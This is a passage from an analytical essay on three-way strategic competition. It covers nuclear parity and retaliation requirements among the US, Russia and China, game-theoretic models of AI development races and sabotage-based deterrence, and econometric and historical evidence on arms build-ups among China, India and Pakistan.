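Krepinevich starts with each state deploying 1,550 weapons, the limit in the US-Russian treaty New START. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* dates the treaty's expiry to February 2026. If the United States doubled its force to 3,100 to match both rivals combined, Russia would need 4,650 to do the same, and China would then need 7,750. Krepinevich calls this a Red Queen's race, in which every state keeps building and none reaches its goal. It is the triangle from the previous section, with every pass-through at twice the stable limit.

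The United States would also need enough surviving weapons to retaliate against one rival and still deter the other. In 1964 Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, estimated that 400 would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. If the United States had 400 left after a Chinese attack and used them all to retaliate, it would have none to deter Russia. It would need 800 surviving weapons, and Krepinevich thinks that arguably means an arsenal twice as large, which neither rival would tolerate.

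Krepinevich also expects crises to be more dangerous with three nuclear powers, because a government in a severe crisis may believe that it will be attacked whatever it does. It then compares striking first with striking second, and the presence of a bystander makes it worse to be hit first. This can outweigh the reason for caution that a third power would seem to create, which is that an attacker uses up weapons and leaves itself weaker against the bystander.

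Both arguments can be right, and which one prevails depends on how many weapons each side loses in an attack. Suppose that three states have 1,000 warheads each and that it takes two warheads to destroy one missile. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker that fires 500 destroys 250. It then has 500 left, while the victim has 750 and the bystander has 1,000, so the attacker has become the weakest of the three. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 of the victim's warheads by firing 200. China has developed a missile that can carry up to ten. These figures assume that every missile is at a fixed, known location, which is not true of missiles on submarines at sea.

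Parity is also a problem for arms control. Nelson and O'Hanlon write that the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it. Russia and China would refuse limits that held their combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France. They conclude that equal ceilings have no "stable resting point" among three states, and propose that governments exchange information about their forces and plans instead of agreeing to binding caps. This might also suit military AI, since caps only work on things that can be counted.

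The deadlock is partly political, though. Suppose the United States and Russia each had a ceiling of 1,550 weapons, Britain and France had 500 between them, and China accepted a ceiling of 600. Russia and China would have 2,150 together, more than the Western total of 2,050, and China would be well below the United States. This would meet both stated objections, but China would have to agree to permanent inferiority. The Quincy Institute is more hopeful about equal terms, and in January 2026 it recommended three-way talks on capping specific warheads and delivery systems at equal levels.

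Parity is easier in a chain. If Pakistan wants to match only India, India only China, and China only the United States, all three can succeed. The contradiction returns if India insists on matching China and Pakistan combined while Pakistan insists on matching India, because both can succeed only if China has no weapons. India has let China build a much larger arsenal than its own, which suggests that India has some other standard for how many weapons are enough.

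Krepinevich expects the competition among America, Russia and China to spread to India, which would build more weapons in response to China, and perhaps then to Pakistan in response to India. One remedy he considers is for the three big powers to increase their arsenals to about 6,000 deployed weapons each, which would make it much harder for countries such as India and Pakistan to join them. This assumes that India compares itself with the great powers for status. But if India cares about whether its own weapons would survive a Chinese attack, 6,000 Chinese warheads would give it a strong reason to build more.

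### Having enough to retaliate

The main reply to the parity argument is that a state needs only enough weapons that those surviving an attack could do terrible damage in return, even if its rivals have more. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, quote Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, as saying that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. They go further and argue that a larger arsenal would not improve deterrence even in the most demanding scenarios.

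All three states can meet this standard at once, whereas they can't all have parity with their two rivals combined. If each has submarines the others can't find, no state's security depends on another being weaker.

Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, accept part of Krepinevich's case. They call the central difficulty the "third man in" problem: Russia attacks, the United States retaliates, and China then faces a country that has spent most of what it had left. Knowing this, an American president might hesitate to retaliate, and Russia and China might be bolder from the start. (They think a joint Russian and Chinese attack extremely unlikely.)

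The number of weapons the United States needs depends on what they are meant to hit. American policy forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, even in reply to an attack on American cities, so the plans cover hundreds of military sites. Many of these are hardened and need more than one warhead, and every new Chinese silo adds another target. Lieber and Press concede that these rules lend some support to the case for a bigger arsenal. But the extra weapons would also threaten Russian and Chinese missiles, and both countries would probably build more in response.

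One proposal is for the United States to keep its existing plans for smaller attacks and smaller enemies, but to answer an all-out attack on its homeland by striking the attacker's cities. About 100 warheads that survived the attack would be enough for Russia, with another 100 in reserve for China, so the number needed would no longer rise with each silo China builds.

Their figures leave a smaller margin than they suggest. They estimate that a state with 1,000 weapons might be guaranteed to have 100 survive. At that rate, it would need 2,000 weapons for 200 to survive, which is more than New START allowed, yet they say that current forces are sufficient. That can be true only if well over a tenth of the force survives, which is likely as long as submarines at sea stay hidden. Lieber and Press themselves warn that better sensors and more accurate missiles are making all nuclear forces easier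 to destroy. If AI speeds that up, the number of weapons a state needs will again depend on what its rivals have.

Threatening cities is also hard to defend. In *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for Tripolar Deterrence*, Payne, Harvey and colleagues (2023) point out that American governments of both parties have rejected it for more than four decades on strategic, legal and moral grounds. Payne and colleagues see no reason for a second major rival to change that. Lieber and Press answer that the current plans would kill millions of civilians anyway, because many of the military targets are in or near cities.

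Analysts disagree about what the weapons have to deter. In Weaver and Woolf (2024), *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment*, Greg Weaver considers conventional aggression and limited nuclear strikes by both rivals as well as all-out attack, and concludes that the United States may need more deployed weapons. A threat to destroy Moscow is not very believable as a reply to one small nuclear explosion on a battlefield. However, the Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* notes that advocates of a build-up have not said whether any finite number of weapons would be enough if Russia and China each kept matching it.

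Against an all-out attack, it is better for a state to measure its forces by how many would survive than by whether they match its opponent's. In a chain, though, the forces a state holds in reserve for one opponent can threaten another. Suppose that India wants 50 warheads to survive for use against Pakistan and another 50 in reserve for China. Only India's plans separate the two groups, and those can change overnight. Pakistan therefore has to take all 100 into account, along with any submarine that India built with China in mind. Any state with two nuclear-armed opponents faces this "third man in" problem, and the way it solves the problem can alarm a neighbour that has only one.

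### Putting pressure on one state through another

Some writers use "triangular" differently, for threats that pass through a third party. Lieberman, in *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, distinguishes two forms. In indirect deterrence, a state that cannot influence its opponent puts pressure on a third state that can. In triangular coercion, a theory Lieberman credits to Sobelman, a weaker state restrains a stronger one by threatening a third party the stronger one cares about.

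Lieberman's example is the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran. Iran could not defeat the United States or Israel, so it threatened the Gulf states' energy installations and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Some observers thought this limited the escalation. This strategy could work only while Washington was unwilling to let its partners bear the damage, and Lieberman doubts that such leverage produces lasting deterrence.

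Triangular coercion requires the threatened state to be a friend of the state being influenced. Pakistan could not restrain China by threatening India, because China would not defend India. India might in principle gain some influence over China by threatening Pakistan, because China could lose a partner. Such threats depend on friendships, whereas a build-up in a chain spreads between rivals, so the pattern of one is a poor guide to the other.

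Indirect deterrence also depends on friendship. India could press China to restrain Pakistan, but Dalton thought China would do so only if India and Pakistan were already mending relations, and by then India would need the help less.

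## Does a third competitor make an AI race more dangerous?

Richardson's equations and Zagare's game deal with arsenals and threats. Models of AI races add the danger that the technology itself may cause a disaster as competitors hurry to build it. Each competitor can go faster by spending less on safety, and the leader takes most of the prize. Most of these models have either two players or a group of players who all regard one another in the same way, so they are more useful for studying how the number of competitors affects the danger than for studying chains.

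### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work cites. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's *enmity*. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

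Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se. The cut costs it something only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. The gain from cutting corners is the same however many teams there are. But a team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

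If every team knows every team's capability, a third team also adds danger by reducing the leader's average lead over the second team, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With a smaller lead, the leader can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken. With the same values, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 75% for three.

The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 63%. With μ = 4, which makes capability matter much more than corner-cutting, adding a third team lowers the chance from 4.7% to 3.1%. In this version only weak teams take risks, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

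### Longer races and more teams

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let the race run for many rounds. Teams earn money from their products along the way, and the fastest share a large final prize. Safe teams move at speed 1 and unsafe teams at a higher speed v. If k of the N teams are safe, the payoffs in each round are

safe: (1 − q) × b/(k + v(N − k)) + q × b/k − c

unsafe: (1 − q) × vb/(k + v(N − k))

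In each round, b is the income the market offers, c is the cost of safety, and q is the chance that unsafe teams are exposed and earn nothing that round. Suppose b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5 and nobody inspects, so q = 0. If one of three teams is unsafe, it earns 1.71 and the other two earn 0.14 each. If all three are safe, they earn 0.33 each, and if all three are unsafe, they earn 1.33 each. The drawback of unsafe development is a probability p that an unsafe team suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

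Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has worked best. When the race is short and the final prize is huge, the teams do better as a group by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v. But copying leads them to be safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(N × H × v), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Between these thresholds, every team ends up cutting corners, although they would all do better if none did.

| Teams (v = 1.5) | Safety is better for all when p is above | Safety spreads when p is above |
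|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |

With a third team, the group fails to act in its own interest under a wider range of conditions, although that interest stays the same. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

Economists have reached similar results for companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. The required reduction is 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. It rises because a lab with more rivals bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more competitors to take the prize from. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with three labs, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,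 a forecasting group. The figures for two labs (53%) and four labs (81%) depend on that assumption, so the increase with each added lab is more informative than the exact percentages.

A later result in the paper may matter more for agreements. In Gan's model, if one of two labs slows down slightly, the other always slows too. With three labs, the others slow only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab keeps by surviving. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, so a third competitor can lead rivals to exploit restraint instead of copying it. Large cuts do slow the others, though not by much. When one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three would cut it to 6%.

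Each of Gan's labs brings its own computing power, so adding a third lab also raises the total. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and total speed and the risk of doom still rise. Above a certain number of firms, the firms race even though each expects to be worse off if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is reached.

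### How people and language models play

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race much like Han's. In each round, a safe choice moved a player 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won the prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds that player had played unsafely, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

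The researchers' preregistered hypotheses were not supported. People played about as unsafely under the 90% cap as under the 60% cap, and their general risk tolerance did not predict their choices. Exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent did. They were also more careful when ahead and less careful when behind, but this effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

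Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to five players. They kept the three risk caps and used the payoffs from Han's model for the larger groups. In two-player races, people chose the unsafe option in 56% of the first five rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33%, and three Gemini models in 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, was unsafe about as often as people were, at 54%. But its choices had little to do with its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

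Only GPT-5.4-nano and another small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, played in the larger groups.

| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

The figures show no steady trend. Each comes from 30 races, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players, so Pham and colleagues do not treat the differences as an effect of group size. Such models also may not follow the game at all. An older open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling a model that it was a risk-taker instead of a cautious player raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than adding a competitor did. The people played only in pairs, so these experiments do not show how a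 third competitor would affect human decisions.

### When it pays to pause

A state may prefer to stop racing if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1 and C is the harm from losing control of the AI, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

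Their formulas give two thresholds for C, which are about 1.6 and 8.9 when two equally capable states compete in a winner-take-all race whose outcome depends closely on capability.

- **C below 1.6.** Each state races whatever the other does.
- **C between 1.6 and 8.9.** Each prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races. A moratorium can hold, but only if they trust each other.
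- **C above 8.9.** Each pauses even if the other races.

If the states' capabilities are unequal, a fourth situation can arise, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Both thresholds are lower when winning brings a smaller advantage or when it is less certain who would win.

Roussel and colleagues leave additional players to later work, but expect that adding them would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is possible. The two thresholds suggest why. Suppose that C is 4 and two states have agreed to pause. If a third state races, each of the two faces a racing rival, and that value of C is no longer high enough to keep either from racing too. The numbers would change in a proper three-state model, but the agreement would probably still need either the third state's consent or a much greater fear of catastrophe.

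A third competitor that is far behind may add less danger. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace, and the risk depends only on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader pauses and lets the follower catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. By the same reasoning, a distant third competitor could race for years without adding to the risk, although the leaders would have to plan for it catching up. They would also need to be able to see how far behind it is. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that abandons restraint can gain a longer lead before its rival reacts.

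### Deterrence by sabotage

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can hold each other back by threatening to race again. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence before it succeeds. The state might start by spying and covertly spoiling the training of a model, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to make the bid. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

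The resemblance is loose. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must notice the bid in time. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to track one another's progress reliably enough. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines. That is true of nuclear deterrence, but a vague red line is riskier when the threat is to strike first.

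Role-playing games offer some evidence on whether such threats would deter. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Spying and cyberattacks were common. Players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Sabotage therefore seemed a natural move to many players, but the prospect of it had not deterred the other side. The paper relies on the recollections of three people who ran the games, and the players risked nothing real. The games had four or more actors but tended to end with two sides, so they offer little evidence about a third state that joins neither.

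A third state can make the threat of sabotage less certain, because each potential saboteur may leave the job to the other. Suppose that A makes a bid for AI dominance, that stopping it is worth 10 to each rival, and that carrying out the sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 5. If B is the only rival, B acts. If C could also act, each would prefer that the other do it, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. When neither has a special duty to act, in equilibrium each holds back half the time, so a quarter of the time nobody acts. B and C could fix this by agreeing on who will act, but that may be hard if they are rivals themselves.

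The third state may also misread the sabotage or cause others to misread it. If B's training run fails, B has to decide whether A did it, C did it, or the software was faulty. The wrong answer could start a conflict between two states that had both refrained from sabotage, and C might want that. Preparing for sabotage also recreates the security trilemma, even before anyone carries it out. If B prepares to disable A's data centres, C has to assume that the same methods would work on its own.

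Finally, the third state may be the target. If A and B can threaten C's AI project but C cannot threaten theirs, what they call stability is, to C, a ban enforced by two stronger states. C could hide its project, seek protection from one of them, or threaten to retaliate in another way, including with nuclear weapons. A and B could not ignore C's project, though, because neither would want to hold back while C went ahead.

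### When each state fears a different rival

None of the models above allows each competitor to measure itself against a different opponent. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams but don't analyze that case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal players, while acknowledging that smaller states may take part.

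Armstrong's model is fairly easy to extend to a chain in which C fears B, B fears A, and A fears neither because its main rival is outside the race. Each state's enmity is 1 towards a rival it fears and 0 towards the others. The table uses the version of the model in which no state knows any capabilities, even its own, with μ = 1. It shows the risk each state accepts (the chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins) and the overall chance of disaster.

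| Who fears whom | A | B | C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fears A (no third state) | 0% | 18% | – | 12% |
| B fears A, C fears B | 0% | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| B fears A and C, C fears B | 19% | 48% | 39% | 41% |
| Loop: each fears one other | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Each fears both others | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

When C joins the race and B measures itself only against A, the overall danger falls only slightly. Some of the extra wins B gets by cutting corners then come at the expense of C, whose success B does not mind. B therefore gains less from cutting corners and takes less risk. Most of the remaining danger comes from C.

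If B fears C as well, the chance of disaster almost quadruples. Even A starts to take less care over safety, because although it does not mind losing, it would rather win than let either of two reckless rivals win. Richardson's equations produced a similar result for arms build-ups, which depended heavily on whether the middle state responded to the one behind it.

The loop is less dangerous than a race in which every state fears both of the others, but only because each state has one enemy instead of two. If each state in the loop split the same total enmity equally between the other two, the result would still be 33%.

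The table assumes that all three states are equally likely to be good at building AI, and that B is either indifferent to C's success or treats it as a catastrophe. India is unlikely to be indifferent if Pakistan gains a powerful military technology, so the second row is probably too hopeful for a race that Pakistan had a real chance of winning. Players in the experiment with pairs of people also tended to take more risks when they were behind, which is another reason for caution. A middle state that measures itself against a stronger rival may always feel behind, even when it has a comfortable lead over the state that measures itself against it.

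## Does the evidence show one country's build-up setting off the next?

The earlier arms-race tables used invented pass-throughs. Economists have tried to measure real ones, mostly from military budgets, which they can compare across many countries and years. Most of the average estimates are positive and below 1, meaning that a state raises its spending when its neighbours or rivals raise theirs, but by a smaller amount. There is much less evidence on whether that increase then leads a third state to spend more.

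### When neighbours or rivals spend more

In *Military Expenditure*, Collier and Hoeffler (2002) compared the *defence burden*, military spending as a share of national income, across 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, using five-year averages. They related each country's burden to wars, income, democracy, population and the combined burden of its neighbours. Where the neighbours' burden was one percentage point higher, the country's own was about 0.6 points higher. The neighbours' burden was the most statistically significant factor in the comparison.

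Collier and Hoeffler imagine Chile spending an extra $100 million on aircraft to get ahead of Argentina. If the two countries were the same size, watched only each other and had a pass-through of 0.6, Chile would have spent an extra $157 million and Argentina an extra $95 million by the time both had finished responding. Chile's lead would be only $62 million.

The estimate is a response to the neighbours as a group, so a country with two equal neighbours responds to each of them at only about 0.3. If three such countries all watch one another, the first ends up 135 higher and the other two 58 higher each. The total is the same as with two countries, about 252, but spread over three budgets. (Collier and Hoeffler's formula for larger groups gives 110 and 33, because it leaves out how the neighbours respond to each other.)

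The figure of 0.6 is probably too high. Neighbours influence each other, so some of the correlation comes from the country's effect on its neighbours. Collier and Hoeffler compared countries with one another as well as over time. If a region has always been dangerous, every country in it may spend heavily without responding to a neighbour's latest budget.

Yesilyurt and Elhorst (2017), in *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures*, dealt with the second problem by comparing each of 144 countries with its own average between 1993 and 2007, after removing worldwide changes. When the average burden of a country's neighbours rose by 10%, its own burden rose by 2.4% in the same year. Because budgets change slowly, the response continues in later years, and their coefficients imply that it eventually reaches about 5%. If only one of a country's five neighbours raised its burden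 by 10%, the eventual response would be about 1%.

Neighbours are also a poor stand-in for rivals. China borders Pakistan, but Pakistan doesn't arm against it. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, therefore looked at military spending by each country's potential enemies, in 98 developing countries from 1981 to 1997. A 10% increase in the enemies' spending raised a country's own military burden by only about 0.4%.

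Responses vary widely around that average. When Dunne and colleagues let the response differ by country, 19 of the 48 responses they could estimate were positive and statistically significant, and five were negative and significant. India and China both had significant positive responses. Pakistan's was positive but not significant, which fits poorly with the idea of a chain because Pakistan is the most clearly focused of the three on a single rival.

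When Dunne and colleagues then allowed for the years in which another country became, or stopped being, a potential enemy, the effect of rivals' spending shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent reaction to rivals' spending may therefore have been a reaction to changing relations. India's result, for example, may partly reflect improved relations with China.

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, measured threat more directly by estimating each country's risk of a deadly clash with another state, for 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. A rise of one percentage point in that risk went with 3% more military spending. At that rate, a crisis that raised India's risk from 5% to 10% would add about 15% to its military budget, far more than any of the estimates above for a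 10% increase in other countries' spending.

If hostility matters more than budgets, a Chinese build-up might prompt one in Pakistan only if it led India to act in ways that worsened its relations with Pakistan. A quiet increase in India's budget might not be enough.

### What the estimates imply for China, India and Pakistan

In 2024 China spent $314 billion on its armed forces, India $86 billion and Pakistan $10 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. The table applies the estimates to a 10% increase in China's spending, or $31 billion, on the assumption that India responds only to China and Pakistan only to India.

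| Estimate used | Response to a 10% increase | India adds | Pakistan adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunne and colleagues, rivals | 0.4% | $0.3 billion | $2 million |
| Yesilyurt and Elhorst, neighbours, same year | 2.4% | $2.1 billion | $60 million |
| Yesilyurt and Elhorst, neighbours, eventually | 5% | $4.3 billion | $250 million |

Even on the highest estimate, Pakistan's budget grows by only 2.5%. But the estimates are worldwide averages, and a bitter rivalry could produce much stronger responses. A total budget can also stay the same when a country changes what it buys. For example, Pakistan could respond to a new Indian weapon by moving money from tanks to missiles without changing its total spending.

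The figures in the last column are also calculated, not observed, by applying the same response twice. None of these studies followed a particular increase from China through India to Pakistan. Yesilyurt and Elhorst found more support for models in which the effects of a change keep spreading from neighbour to neighbour than for models in which they stop at the first neighbour. This is some evidence that effects can spread beyond the first neighbour, but not that they did so in South Asia.

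### Tests on the three countries

Researchers who study particular countries often use a test devised by the economist Clive Granger. To see whether India's military spending influences Pakistan's, they forecast Pakistan's budget from its own past budgets, then forecast it again with India's past budgets included. If including India's budgets improves the forecast by more than chance would explain, they say India's spending "Granger-causes" Pakistan's.

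Granger causality is weaker than causation in the everyday sense. If India and Pakistan both responded to a war in Afghanistan, and India's budget moved a year earlier, India would appear to cause Pakistan's increase. If Pakistan learned of a planned Indian purchase and bought its own weapons first, Pakistan would appear to be the cause. The test can also miss real influence, because annual budgets give only a few dozen observations per country and a response within the same year may not count. *Military expenditure and Granger causality* (Dunne and Smith, 2010) critically reviews research that uses such tests on military spending.

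Studies of India and Pakistan disagree. Economists who examined military spending from 1949 to 2003 found that each country's spending influenced the other's. Later work, which tested the relationship on many artificial series resembling the original data, found that India's spending influenced Pakistan's but not the reverse. Dunne and colleagues also describe 1994 work by Ido Oren, who noted that earlier studies had produced every possible combination of signs and statistical significance. After accounting for the level of hostility between the two countries, Oren found that each spent *less* when the other spent more.

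*Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) notes that researchers have studied rival countries with many models and datasets and found little sign of a clear-cut arms race.

Vadikar and Bhadeshiya (2026), in *A game theory for peace or conflict and peace equilibrium in South Asia*, also included China. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecasts each country's spending from all the countries' past spending, with a correction for long-run relationships. In the short run, India's spending influenced Pakistan's but not the reverse, while India's and China's spending influenced each other. The one-way link from India to Pakistan is what one would expect in a chain. India's influence on China is harder to reconcile with accounts in which Chinese strategists seldom think about India. One possible explanation is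 that both economies grew for decades and both budgets grew with them, which makes it easy to mistake a shared trend for a response.

A sharper test would be whether China's past budgets help predict Pakistan's, and whether they stop helping once India's budgets are included. Both should be true if Chinese increases affect Pakistan's budgets only through India's. Separate results for China and India and for India and Pakistan are weaker evidence, because the Indian increases that worry Pakistan may not be the ones that China caused.

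Total spending may also be the wrong measure. Robertson, Yuan and Mudiyanselage (2020) concluded in *China, India and the contest for the Indo-Pacific* that China and India were not in a traditional arms race but might be in one over new technologies and military modernisation.

### Missile tests that did not match

Missile tests are more specific evidence than budgets, and both India and Pakistan announce them. Dalton and Tandler (2012), in *Understanding the Arms "Race" in South Asia*, counted 60 Indian and 55 Pakistani tests of nuclear-capable missiles between 1998 and July 2012. The totals are close, but the timing differed. India tested ten missiles between April 2000 and April 2002, while Pakistan tested none. In 2003 India held ten tests and Pakistan four, and in 2011 India held one and Pakistan five.

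Dalton and Tandler found only one period when missile tests looked like deliberate signalling. India mobilised its forces after a terrorist attack on its parliament in December 2001, and a second attack in May 2002 revived the crisis. Pakistan then tested three missiles in four days. Most of the other tests seem to have followed engineering schedules.

The missiles also became less alike. Until about 2006, India and Pakistan were both developing medium-range missiles. India then moved to longer ranges, and in April 2012 it tested the Agni V, which can fly 5,000 km, much farther than needed to reach Pakistan. Pakistan worked more on short-range weapons, including the Nasr, with a range of 60 km. Dalton and Tandler concluded that India was building mainly to deter China, while Pakistan was building to deter an Indian conventional attack. In their view, the two were "running on different tracks"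 and were not in a classic arms race.

This is strong evidence against a two-sided race in which each country copies the other's last move, but weaker evidence against a chain. In a chain, India has little reason to respond to Pakistan, and Pakistan may respond to an Indian missile with something other than a similar missile. Dalton and Tandler themselves describe a triangle in which competition between China and India spills over to Pakistan.

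But the correlation would also be missing if neither country were responding to anyone. The number of tests per year is a crude measure, since governments plan tests years ahead and the study covers only about 15 years. The purpose of each weapon is better evidence for a chain.

Pakistan has developed some weapons in response to particular Indian weapons or plans. When it first tested its Babur cruise missile in 2005, President Pervez Musharraf mentioned talk of India buying American Patriot missile defences and said the Babur "improves the balance". Pakistan developed the Nasr missile in response to an Indian plan, known as Cold Start, for a rapid conventional attack that would stop short of provoking nuclear war.

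These are responses to India, but they don't show that China's build-up led to Pakistan's through India. India designed Cold Start for a war with Pakistan, so Pakistan would have had a reason to build the Nasr even if China had not built up its forces. The Agni V is a better test because India built it in response to the threat from China, and by 2012 Pakistan had not tried to match its range.

The Arihant submarine is a clearer case of one build-up prompting another along the chain. Dalton and Tandler report that Pakistani analysts expected their country to put the Babur on submarines to restore the balance in the Indian Ocean. Pakistan also responded later to India's growing reach. In 2015 it tested the Shaheen-III, with a range of 2,750 km, and Khalid Kidwai explained that Pakistan wanted to be able to hit the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where India might otherwise base nuclear forces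 out of range. A study that ended in 2012 may therefore have missed some of Pakistan's response.

*Emerging force balances and postures in South Asia* takes a different view from Dalton and Tandler, describing more than half a century of action and reaction in which Pakistan has responded proportionately to India's forces and plans. It also reports that since the 2020 crisis between India and China on their disputed border in Ladakh, India has lost some of its conventional advantage over Pakistan and relied more on missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Pressure from China may therefore make Pakistan safer from an Indian ground attack while making Indian missiles a bigger worry. A simple chain of build-ups from China to India to Pakistan leaves out both effects.

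### China, India, Pakistan and the bomb

The most familiar example of a chain reaction is the spread of nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan built a bomb in the following years. In 1984 George Shultz, then the US secretary of state, summed up the idea as "proliferation begets proliferation".

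The sequence is less clear when each step is examined separately. India first tested a nuclear weapon in 1974, almost ten years after China did, and did not test again until 1998. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that a government mainly worried about China would have moved faster and more steadily. Indira Gandhi's government was losing popularity and facing a national rail strike at the time of the 1974 test, and Sagan thought domestic politics explained the timing better.

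China probably still mattered. It gave Indian scientists and politicians a reason to want the option of a bomb, and Gandhi's political troubles may only have influenced when India used that option. When India tested again in 1998, its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to President Clinton that India had a nuclear-armed state on its border that had attacked it in 1962. Vajpayee also had a political reason to point to China, which was a more respectable justification in Washington than Pakistan or national pride.

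Pakistan's nuclear programme was a response to India, but it began before India had tested a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, gathered the country's scientists in January 1972 to start work on a weapon, weeks after India had defeated Pakistan in a conventional war and helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. India's test in 1974 made the work more urgent, but Pakistan would probably have wanted a bomb after that defeat even if China had never built one.

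The fastest reaction came in May 1998, when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons 17 days after India did. Pakistan had been able to build a weapon for about a decade by then, so India's tests prompted it to display a capability it already had. China, at the start of the supposed chain, had also directly helped Pakistan, at the end of it, by giving it uranium and a bomb design.

Looking only at countries that built the bomb also makes chain reactions seem more common than they are. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. After China's test, American officials worried that India, Japan, Taiwan, Australia and others might follow, but only India went on to test a weapon. North Korea's first test, in 2006, did not lead South Korea or Japan to build nuclear weapons either.

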